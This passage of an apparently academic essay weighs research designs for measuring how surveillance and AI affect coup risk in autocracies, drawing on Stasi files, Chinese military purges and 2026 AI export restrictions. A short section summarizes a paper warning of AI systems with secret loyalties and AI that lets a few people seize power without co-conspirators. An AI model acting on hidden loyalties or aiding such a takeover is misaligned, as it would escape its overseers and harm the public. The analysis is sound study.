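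Lichter and colleagues compared pairs of neighbouring counties in different districts. A county might still have had more informers because its own residents were more rebellious, so they predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district. This isolates the part of the density that came from the district office's general approach. They also checked whether counties that later had more informers already differed in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. Within the pairs, they found no significant differences in voter turnout, support for extremist parties, unemployment or self-employment.

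The outcome data come mostly from surveys of East Germans after reunification in 1990. Where the density of informers was one standard deviation (0.14 percentage points) higher, people trusted strangers about 0.1 standard deviations less and were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. They also earned about €84 less a month and spent more time unemployed.

These are lasting effects on ordinary citizens, not on the ruling elite. Lichter and colleagues did not study dismissals, defections or coups. The results also capture everything the local Stasi did, not just the work of its informers. Magdeburg district, for example, accounted for 8% of the population but 17% of the telephone conversations the Stasi tapped.

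The method could still work for officers. Suppose two military counterintelligence offices watch neighbouring garrisons, one much more closely than the other, while the same defence ministry posts, pays and promotes the officers in both. Researchers could then estimate the effect of being watched by comparing resignations, transfer requests or contacts between officers. Getting the files would be difficult, and researchers may have to wait until the regime falls. The Stasi destroyed some of its records in late 1989, and many of the rest survived because protesters occupied its offices.

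### Chinese localities that switched off monitoring

In China, three localities switched off Zero Trust, a corruption-detection system, while Ningxiang kept it running. All four are in Hunan province, so they share a provincial government. A study could compare officials who were no longer monitored with officials in trial areas that kept the system.

The number of officials caught would be a misleading outcome measure. Switching off the software removes its alerts, so recorded cases could fall even if corruption rose. A better measure would come from outside the system, such as land-sale prices, independent audits or officials' applications to move elsewhere.

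The localities also did not switch the system off at random. If the most corrupt officials fought it hardest, corruption would be higher in the places that dropped it even if monitoring had no effect. Researchers would need to find a shutdown whose cause was unrelated to corruption, such as a budget cut or a provincial ruling on who could search personal data. Only three shutdowns are known, and they may reflect only two decisions, because Mayang county belongs to the city of Huaihua and both switched the system off.

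A successful study could show whether officials behave differently when software stops monitoring them. If they started meeting and trading favours more openly, that would suggest that monitoring had kept them apart. The study could not measure an effect on coups, because county officials command no troops.

### Delivery dates of surveillance systems

Governments received surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare autocracies that already had one with those that did not yet. Carter and Carter used the dates of Huawei's projects to measure digital repression. Researchers could use the same method with coup attempts as the outcome, making it the only design here that could directly estimate an effect of surveillance on coups.

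Carter and Carter note that Huawei usually takes several years to carry out a project after committing to it, so a study that counts exposure from the commitment date can underestimate the system's effect. Suppose a working system cuts the yearly risk of a coup attempt from 4% to 2%, but three of the ten years counted as exposed come before it is running. The measured risk would then be 2.6%, and detecting the smaller difference would take more than twice as much data.

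By 2019 Huawei had installed its "Safe City" systems, which send video to police command centres, in 700 cities across more than 100 countries. A system in a provincial port should do little to stop officers from seizing the capital, so a study should use the date when the capital's system started working. The spread of these systems also leaves fewer autocracies for comparison. Those still without a Huawei system may be unusually poor or isolated, or may have built their own.

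Many of the records describe technology that barely reaches the elite. In Beraja and colleagues' data on international trade in surveillance AI, the average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 import deals, 6.4 of them for smart-city systems. The data also include sales to private companies. However, Venezuela's "fatherland card", which the Chinese company ZTE helped create, could help the government find disloyal party members and officials because it records people's party membership, voting, finances and social media use.

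The biggest problem is that governments buy surveillance when they face unrest, which can make it look more dangerous to rulers than it is. Two comparisons could reduce this bias:

- Autocracies with a working system could be compared with autocracies that had signed a contract but were still waiting. Both groups wanted the technology, though a frightened ruler might press the supplier to finish early.
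- Researchers could focus on deliveries that China's own plans set in motion. Huawei's transfers jumped in 2014, when China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme expanded in sub-Saharan Africa. But the programme also brought loans and roads, which could affect coups in other ways.

Even with these improvements, the sample would be small. Carter and Carter's data cover 64 recipient countries. If all of them were autocracies, each had a working surveillance system for ten years, and researchers found an equal number of comparison years, a study would have only about a 55% chance of detecting that surveillance had halved the risk of a coup attempt, though a study of purges would have a better chance.

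### The exposure of Pegasus

A sudden loss of spyware would be a more direct test, since governments can use it to monitor a general's phone. In July 2021, journalists exposed the use of Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. That November, the United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology, and Israel shortened the list of countries to which Israeli companies could sell such tools.

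The exposed group would be autocracies that had been using Pegasus, and the comparison group would be similar autocracies that used other spyware or none. Coups are too rare to use as the outcome. If ten autocracies each lost Pegasus for two years, and each had a 2% yearly risk of a coup, researchers would expect only 0.4 coups in total. They could instead count dismissals, arrests and defections of senior officials each month.

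It is not clear that rulers lost much, however. NSO's customers are mostly secret, the restrictions did not necessarily disable spyware that a government already had, and other companies sold similar products. Officials also learned from the news that someone might be reading their messages. A minister who stopped discussing politics by phone in August 2021 could have been reacting to the publicity rather than to any change in surveillance.

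The four months between the exposure and the restrictions might help to separate these effects. If officials changed their behavior in July, the publicity is the likelier cause, but if they changed only when their government could no longer get updates or buy a replacement, the loss of the tool is more plausible. Researchers would need to know when each government lost access, which public records do not show.

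Researchers could also compare officials whose numbers appeared on the leaked list with colleagues of the same rank whose numbers did not. The listed officials may have been selected because they were already under suspicion, but comparing both groups' careers before and after July 2021 would remove some of this difference between them. In Kazakhstan, for example, researchers could follow both groups through the purge of January 2022, although one country in crisis would not show what happens elsewhere.

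### The 2026 restrictions on AI models and chips

Three days after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a US order barring foreign nationals from using them took effect on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

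This abrupt cut-off fails as a natural experiment. No autocrat caused it, which would help isolate the effect of AI, but the event must also change the thing under study. There is no public evidence that any police force, army or intelligence service in an autocracy was using either model. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, too short a time for an agency to build it into a monitoring system. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

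An agency that had been using Fable 5 could also have switched to something else. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order did not affect its other models. There is also no clean comparison group, because American users lost access too. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. Their behaviour can't be used to predict how an autocrat's security service would behave.

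The suspension lasted 19 days. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected number of coups in all 92 autocracies over that period is

92 × 0.02 × 19/365 ≈ 0.1.

Even if every secret police force in the world had depended on Fable 5, the episode could not have revealed an effect on coups.

US restrictions on advanced AI models may have taught rulers not to depend on American AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Researchers could test whether autocracies that had relied on American AI then moved faster towards Chinese or freely downloadable models than other autocracies did. This would measure what governments bought, not whether insiders turned on them.

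The chip rule of November 2026 could last much longer. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold excludes small customers, and data centres that already served companies based in those countries have 90 days to get a licence.

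The rule directly affects companies, but it could indirectly affect a security agency whose Chinese supplier had trained or run its software on rented chips abroad. The exposed group would be governments that bought from such suppliers, and the comparison group would be governments whose suppliers had enough computing power elsewhere. A plausible outcome would be delays in new software, followed by changes in how often the exposed governments dismissed officials.

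That chain could break at several points. Cameras and software already in use would keep working, suppliers could switch to other chips, and the US government might grant licences. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, so as of early December 2026 there is no effect to measure. Comparing companies just above and just below the threshold could eventually be useful, but Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to the affected customers. If many do so, the companies near the threshold will no longer be comparable.

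### Failed and successful coups

Researchers can also study the reverse effect, of coups on digital repression. Whether a coup attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, such as whether the ruler happens to leave a building an hour before the soldiers arrive. Comparing countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed could therefore show how a change of ruler affects censorship and surveillance.

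Comparing how digital repression changes after successful and failed coups requires far fewer coups than a study that treats coups as the outcome. Experts rate digital repression every year, so each coup attempt has scores from before and after it. With 40 successful and 40 failed attempts, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups of about 0.63 standard deviations in the change in repression.

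However, luck is only part of the explanation. In Baker and colleagues' model, stronger regimes are more likely to defeat a coup, and a strong regime may also be better at surveillance. Researchers could compare only attempts that accounts from the time describe as very close, but that would shrink the sample and rely on judgments people made after they knew the result.

A failed coup also changes repression, as it did in Turkey after 2016. If repression rose by one point after both successful and failed coups, comparing them would show no difference, even though both had increased it. Adding similar countries with no coup attempt would help reveal the increase.

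The results could also show how many years after a coup researchers should leave out when they study the opposite effect.

### Which designs could establish what

The designs with the most credible comparisons measure the outcomes furthest from coups. Comparisons across borders between surveillance offices would give the best evidence on officials' behaviour, because they can include many similar units, and surveillance can differ for reasons that have little to do with the people being watched. Delivery dates offer the best chance of measuring effects on elite turnover and the only realistic chance of measuring effects on coups.

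| Design | Officials' behaviour | Turnover in the elite | Coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders between surveillance offices | Strong evidence, if files survive | Possible within one country | No |
| Delivery dates of surveillance systems | No | Possible with about 15 years of data | Very large effects only |
| Shutdowns of Zero Trust | Possible for local officials | Local posts only | No |
| Exposure of Pegasus | Possible, if researchers can identify the customers | Possible, but hard to separate from publicity | No |
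| Chip rule of November 2026 | Too early to know | Possible, if it delays surveillance software | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No | No |
| Failed and successful coups | No | No | Effect of coups on repression only |

A study of elite turnover is probably the best use of the existing data. It needs less than a third as many country-years as a study to detect a halving of successful coups, and dismissals are closer to a coup than changes in everyday behaviour are. But turnover cannot be used as a proxy for coup risk, because a purge can lower that risk by removing plotters or raise it by provoking the officers who remain.

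### Why older systems may be a poor guide

All of these designs except the 2026 restrictions mainly concern technology that gives information to people. A camera system identifies a face or a program flags a bank transfer, and then an officer decides what to do. AI that acts on its own could also choose whom to investigate, freeze accounts or direct armed drones.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove an old barrier to seizing power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people might be enough. The paper warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

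Older surveillance systems mainly affected how easily a ruler could discover the people a plotter needed, but could not replace those people. A study might correctly find that cameras and message-reading software reduced coup attempts between 2010 and 2025, and still be a poor guide to the effect of a system that a security chief could use without recruiting anyone. Such a system could even make coups more likely. Machines that followed orders might protect a ruler from disobedient soldiers, but whoever controlled the machines would not need co-conspirators who could betray the plot.

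Collecting more data will not solve this, because the technology changes faster than coups accumulate. Suppose older AI systems reduce coup risk by 20% and newer, more independent ones raise it by 50%. A study that covers 12 years of the older systems and three years of the newer ones would find an average reduction of 6%, which is wrong for both kinds of system.

The older evidence would still be relevant wherever people have to act on what the software finds, such as when soldiers must arrest a general. Researchers could make that evidence more useful by recording what each system could do without human approval and who could give it orders. They could then estimate the effects of different systems separately, although each estimate would be based on even fewer coups.

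## Signs to watch when coups are rare

If AI is already changing the risk of coups, counts of coups may not show it for many years. Changes inside the ruling elite may appear sooner, but they could point to either of two outcomes. AI could make a ruler safer from coups by exposing plots, or it could make the state easier for a faction to capture, because the people who control the monitoring can hide their own plot or use what they learn against rivals.

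### What a quiet year shows

Suppose ten autocracies start using AI to monitor their elites. One hypothesis is that this lowers each regime's yearly risk of a successful coup to 1%, and another is that it raises the risk to 4%. An observer initially thinks the two are equally likely.

The chance that none of the ten regimes has a coup in a given year is

- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if the risk is 1%
- 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665 if the risk is 4%

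Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the probability that AI lowers the risk:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.665) ≈ 0.58.

A year without a coup therefore raises the probability only from 50% to 58%, because such a year is likely under both hypotheses. The chances of five coup-free years under the two hypotheses are 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 and 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.130, so five such years would raise the probability to 82%. Reaching 95% would take nearly ten. A coup is much more informative. If exactly one of the ten regimes had a coup in the first year, the probability would fall from 50% to about 25%.

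The calculation assumes that all ten regimes face the same risk and that a coup in one regime or year doesn't change the chance of a coup in another. Real coups cluster, which makes quiet years less informative. In the extreme case where all ten regimes had a coup together or not at all, five quiet years would raise the probability only to 54%.

AI might also make no difference. If the observer starts by giving equal weight to a risk of 1%, an unchanged risk of 2% and a risk of 4%, the observer's probabilities for them become 55%, 33% and 12% after five quiet years. Some years only look quiet because nobody outside the regime heard about a failed plot.

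### Counting China's purged officers

The same arithmetic applies to any other sign. A purge is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

Purge records for many countries are out of date. Sudduth's data, compiled from news reports, end in 2003, before most digital repression began. Researchers can track ministers by comparing cabinet lists from year to year, though a list alone doesn't show whether a minister who left was dismissed, retired or died.

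The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2026) keeps a much newer record, a database of purged Chinese generals and lieutenant generals that runs to 20 February 2026. It leaves out lower ranks because too little public information about them exists. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, count 36 officers officially purged since 2022 and 65 more who were missing or potentially purged.

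The 65 cases are less certain because they are inferred from officers missing important meetings. An absent officer may be ill or come back. Wang Qiang, who led one of China's five regional commands, disappeared from view and probably faced an investigation, but he reappeared before losing the post.

Later announcements added to the record, but the counts overlap.

| Date in 2026 | Officers | What the count covers |
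|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 36 | Official purges since 2022 |
| 20 February | 65 | Others missing or potentially purged since 2022 |
| June | 6 | Generals removed from the national legislature |
| October | 16 | Military figures whose expulsion from the Communist Party its Central Committee confirmed |

The June figure comes from Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (2026), and the October figure from Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The counts of 36 and 16 both appear to include Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, so the two counts together cover between 36 and 50 officers.

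A dataset could also easily count Zhang Youxia's purge several times, because it happened in stages. The defence ministry announced an investigation on 24 January, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that he lost his seat on the state Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, on 28 August. Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026) reports that the government announced his removal for alleged disloyalty and corruption on 21 September. The Central Committee confirmed his expulsion in October. The January date is best for studying how other officers react, because they could respond from then on.

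The October figure also doesn't show that purges sped up that month. Lin and colleagues explain that a full meeting of the Central Committee has to review cases against its own members, so expulsions bunch around its meetings.

Attendance at those meetings is a quicker but rougher sign. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that 279 of the 376 members named in 2022 attended in October. IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) describes an analysis that treats absentees as probably finished politically. Wang's reappearance is a reason to wait for confirmation before drawing that conclusion.

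### A secure ruler or a frightened one

China's leader, Xi Jinping, removed most of the high command without any publicly known attempt to stop him, which suggests he had little to fear from the commanders. In the CSIS collection, John Culver expects the purges to make the army more politically reliable, including in a crisis like that of 1989, when senior commanders at first opposed using troops against protesters in Beijing.

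The same purges could come from fear. Another contributor, Thomas Christensen, dismisses the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia as a "red herring" because corruption was common throughout the army. He argues that Xi either saw Zhang as a direct political threat or took slow progress on military goals as a sign of disloyalty. A third contributor, Taylor Fravel, thinks the depth of the purge points to dissatisfaction with the army's performance, which need not involve fear of a coup.

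Official statements don't establish whether a purge stopped a real plot. The Chinese army's newspaper wrote that expelling top generals had eliminated a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) credits the leadership with removing serious hidden dangers in the party, state and military. A ruler could approve such statements after surviving a plot or to justify removing harmless rivals.

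If Sudduth is right that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, a large purge could come from a ruler who is safe this year but worried about next year.

A purge may also follow a plot that outsiders never saw. Koga (2013) argues that both failed and successful coups temporarily make it harder for the elite to organise another, which gives the ruler an opportunity to purge. This argument appears in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, the dissertation behind Sudduth's article.

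Suppose 60% of frightened rulers and 50% of secure ones would carry out a purge on this scale. An observer who started at even odds would, after seeing the purge, put the probability that the ruler was frightened at only 55%. These percentages are assumptions, but the arguments on both sides give little reason to think the true gap is large.

A count of purges also doesn't show who directed them. Culver recounts that after the 1989 crackdown, two half-brothers with top military posts, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, manoeuvred to remove generals who had opposed it. Six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts by mid-1992. The Yangs then lost their own military positions that year, after a struggle with Deng Xiaoping's faction. Researchers who code every purge as serving the ruler would miss this kind of contest, the kind most relevant to capture by a faction.

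There appears to be no public evidence that AI surveillance identified any of the officers purged since 2022. Even if Xi's motives were clear, we could therefore infer little about the effect of AI.

### Who fills the empty posts

Appointments can help separate the explanations, because a ruler who trusts the army again should be more willing to give its officers permanent commands. To measure this, Lin and colleagues listed 52 of the most important posts in the Chinese military and checked who held each one. In February 2026, 11 had a permanent holder, 23 had an interim or acting one, 12 appeared vacant and the status of about six was unknown. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders.

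Acting commanders may be less dangerous to a ruler because they need the ruler's approval to keep the job and have had less time to build a following. But long vacancies can also mean that the ruler has run out of trusted candidates, or that the candidates lack experience. Fravel notes that officers usually need three to five years in a grade before promotion, and that the purges removed more than a third of the pool of candidates for the top regional and service commands.

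A ruler's personal choice of an officer is poor evidence that the officer is loyal. Xi promoted 35 officers to full general or admiral from 2020 onwards, and Lin and colleagues class 29 of them as confirmed or potential purges. A better measure would record whom the new appointees had served with. If most had served under the same commander, that commander could have a faction, whereas appointees from many different units would find it harder to organise. Officers who once served together may also dislike each other, so shared service shows only an opportunity to conspire.

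Zhang Shengmin's promotion is a sign to watch. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that he is the only member of the Central Military Commission besides Xi, and that he helps oversee discipline within the military. He joined the Politburo, the party's top governing body, in October. His rise could mean that Xi has found a reliable investigator. It also gives one general influence over both command and investigations, which would be valuable to a faction if he joined one, though nothing public suggests that he has.

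### Cohesion, personalism and coalition size

The broader measures of elite politics rely heavily on expert judgment. V-Party rates parties at elections, so years can pass between scores, and Martínez Pérez used data only up to 2023. V-Party's cohesion score cannot distinguish loyalty from silence, so a rise would support the "safer from coups" interpretation more clearly if defections and dissenting votes in secret ballots also fell.

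Measures of personalism have a more concrete basis. Geddes and colleagues built an index from questions such as whether the ruler personally controls the security service, decides who gets high office and has officers imprisoned or killed without a fair trial. The index covers 1946 to 2010, so it ends before most of the technology had spread. In V-Party, experts also judge how far a party serves its leader's personal will. A higher score could mean that rivals can no longer organise a reshuffling coup. It could also mean that a faction needs to capture only one office, or that insiders have turned to assassination.

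Researchers who use the index alongside purge data also need to avoid counting the same event twice. If a ruler executes ten generals, the purge count rises, and the personalism score may rise for the same reason.

Coalition size is harder to measure at the top. V-Dem's yearly survey includes a question about the share of adults in groups that support the regime, and the lowest category is about 1% or less. In a country of 50 million adults, a coalition could shrink from 400,000 people to 400 without leaving that category, although this kind of change matters most for coups. A list of the people who command troops near the capital, control the security services or sit on the main decision-making body would be more useful, if it were updated whenever one of them lost the post.

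If the ruler shrinks the coalition by dismissing commanders and keeping one security chief, fewer people are left who could plot, which suggests the regime is safer from coups. But the chief now holds a larger share of power, which suggests a faction could capture the regime more easily.

### Defections and leaked wiretap lists

News reports, asylum cases and defectors' own statements can reveal defections within days. Researchers would need to record each defector's job, because a diplomat's departure is weaker evidence about coup risk than a presidential guard officer's. Engineers and intelligence officers who defect after running the monitoring would be the most informative, since they could describe who had access to it.

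Defections may fall because the elite has become more loyal, or because the government has taken officials' passports or kept their families in the country. Researchers should check whether officials could still travel before treating a fall as a sign of loyalty. A wave of defections can also have a cause unrelated to surveillance, such as a losing war.

Leaked target lists are one of the few sources that show who was watching whom. If an agency loyal to the ruler compiled a list of only commanders and ministers, that would be consistent with central control. A faction may have been using the spyware if the list included the ruler, as the Pegasus list did in Kazakhstan.

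Leaks are also unpredictable and often come late. Titova and colleagues cite Guatemala, where the extent of repression during the civil war emerged only years later, partly through secret police files. A year without a leak is therefore weak evidence that factions were not spying on each other.

### Three things researchers could start recording

No public dataset appears to show who controls the monitoring of elites in each country. Researchers could start building one by using laws, decrees, government contracts, court judgments and reliable news reports to answer three questions.

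The first sign is the number of agencies that can search surveillance data on officers and officials without another agency's permission. Researchers may find these agencies named in surveillance laws, in contracts that identify the user, or in court judgments that show which agency supplied the evidence. In Turkey, for example, the ByLock cases establish that the intelligence agency obtained the messages, so researchers could count at least one agency.

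A second agency able to detect plots makes a hidden coup harder but factional spying more likely, so it could make the ruler safer or less safe. Suppose each agency has a 5% chance of having a disloyal chief, independently of the others. With one agency, there is a 5% chance that no chief is loyal. With two, that chance falls to 0.05² = 0.25%, but the chance that at least one chief is disloyal rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. To hide a coup from the ruler, plotters must control every agency that could detect it, but they need only one to blackmail a rival.

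Coders would also need to find out whether the same body monitors the ruler's guards and the regular army. They could classify each country as having one body for both, separate bodies, no known monitoring of one force, or too little information. They could use decrees that set up military counterintelligence and reports of which agency arrested a guard officer. The measure should include the guards because they can take part in coups, as in Niger in 2023, when the commander of the Presidential Guard led one. If one body watches both forces, its chief could conceal a plot that involved both. Separate bodies could expose each other's plots, but they might also invent accusations.

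Coders could also record who can change the systems or switch them off. This includes who controls user accounts, watch lists and the threshold for an alert, and whether a change needs a second agency's approval. The most likely sources are maintenance contracts and accounts of past shutdowns. Local officials in Hunan switched off Zero Trust, so coders could record local control there. A foreign supplier can also cut off a service, as Anthropic did when it suspended its models in June 2026. The systems would be easier to capture if one security chief controlled them, and harder if two agencies had to agree to any change and officials followed that rule.

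All three measures need separate answers for "unknown" and "none". Otherwise a government that stopped publishing contracts would appear to have fewer agencies watching its elite. Two coders could classify the same documents independently, record how confident they were and publish how often they agreed. They could then test the method on fallen regimes whose archives have opened, by classifying only documents that were public at the time and checking their answers against the archives.

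### Reading the signs together

Several signs can come from one event. Suppose a purge, a rise in personalism and a smaller coalition are each twice as likely if AI has made the ruler safer than if it hasn't. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI has made the ruler safer would raise that to 89% after treating the three signs as independent evidence. But if the purge caused the other two, they add no evidence, and the observer should raise it only to 67%.

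The readings below are most useful when they come from different sources and when the change follows the adoption of a monitoring system.

| Sign | Favours "safer from coups" | Favours "easier for a faction to capture" | Why it may favour neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purges and dismissals | Purges end and the remaining officers stay loyal | One faction's rivals keep losing their posts | Secure and frightened rulers both purge |
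| Military appointments | Permanent commanders come from many networks | Most new commanders share a patron other than the ruler | Vacancies may reflect a shortage of experienced officers |
| Party cohesion | Open disagreement and hidden dissent both fall | Public unity rises while defections or secret opposition grow | Experts may mistake silence for loyalty |
| Personalism | Rivals lose the means to organise | One aide or security chief controls access to the ruler | Purges may also raise the score, and assassination may replace coups |
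| Coalition size | Fewer people can organise a coup | The few who remain control more of the state | Broad surveys miss changes among top commanders |
| Public defections | Defections fall although officials can still travel | Guard officers or surveillance staff defect | War, pay or travel bans may explain the change |
| Leaked wiretap lists | A loyal agency watches possible plotters | Agencies watch the ruler or each other | A listed number does not prove surveillance |
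| Agencies with access | Several independent agencies can expose a plot | One agency has sole access, or rival agencies use the data against each other | Secret access may be missing from the count |
| Monitoring of guards and army | Separate bodies watch each force | One chief watches both | Separate bodies may still answer to one person |
| Control of the systems | Changes need approval from two independent agencies | One chief or supplier can alter or disable them alone | Formal rules may differ from practice |
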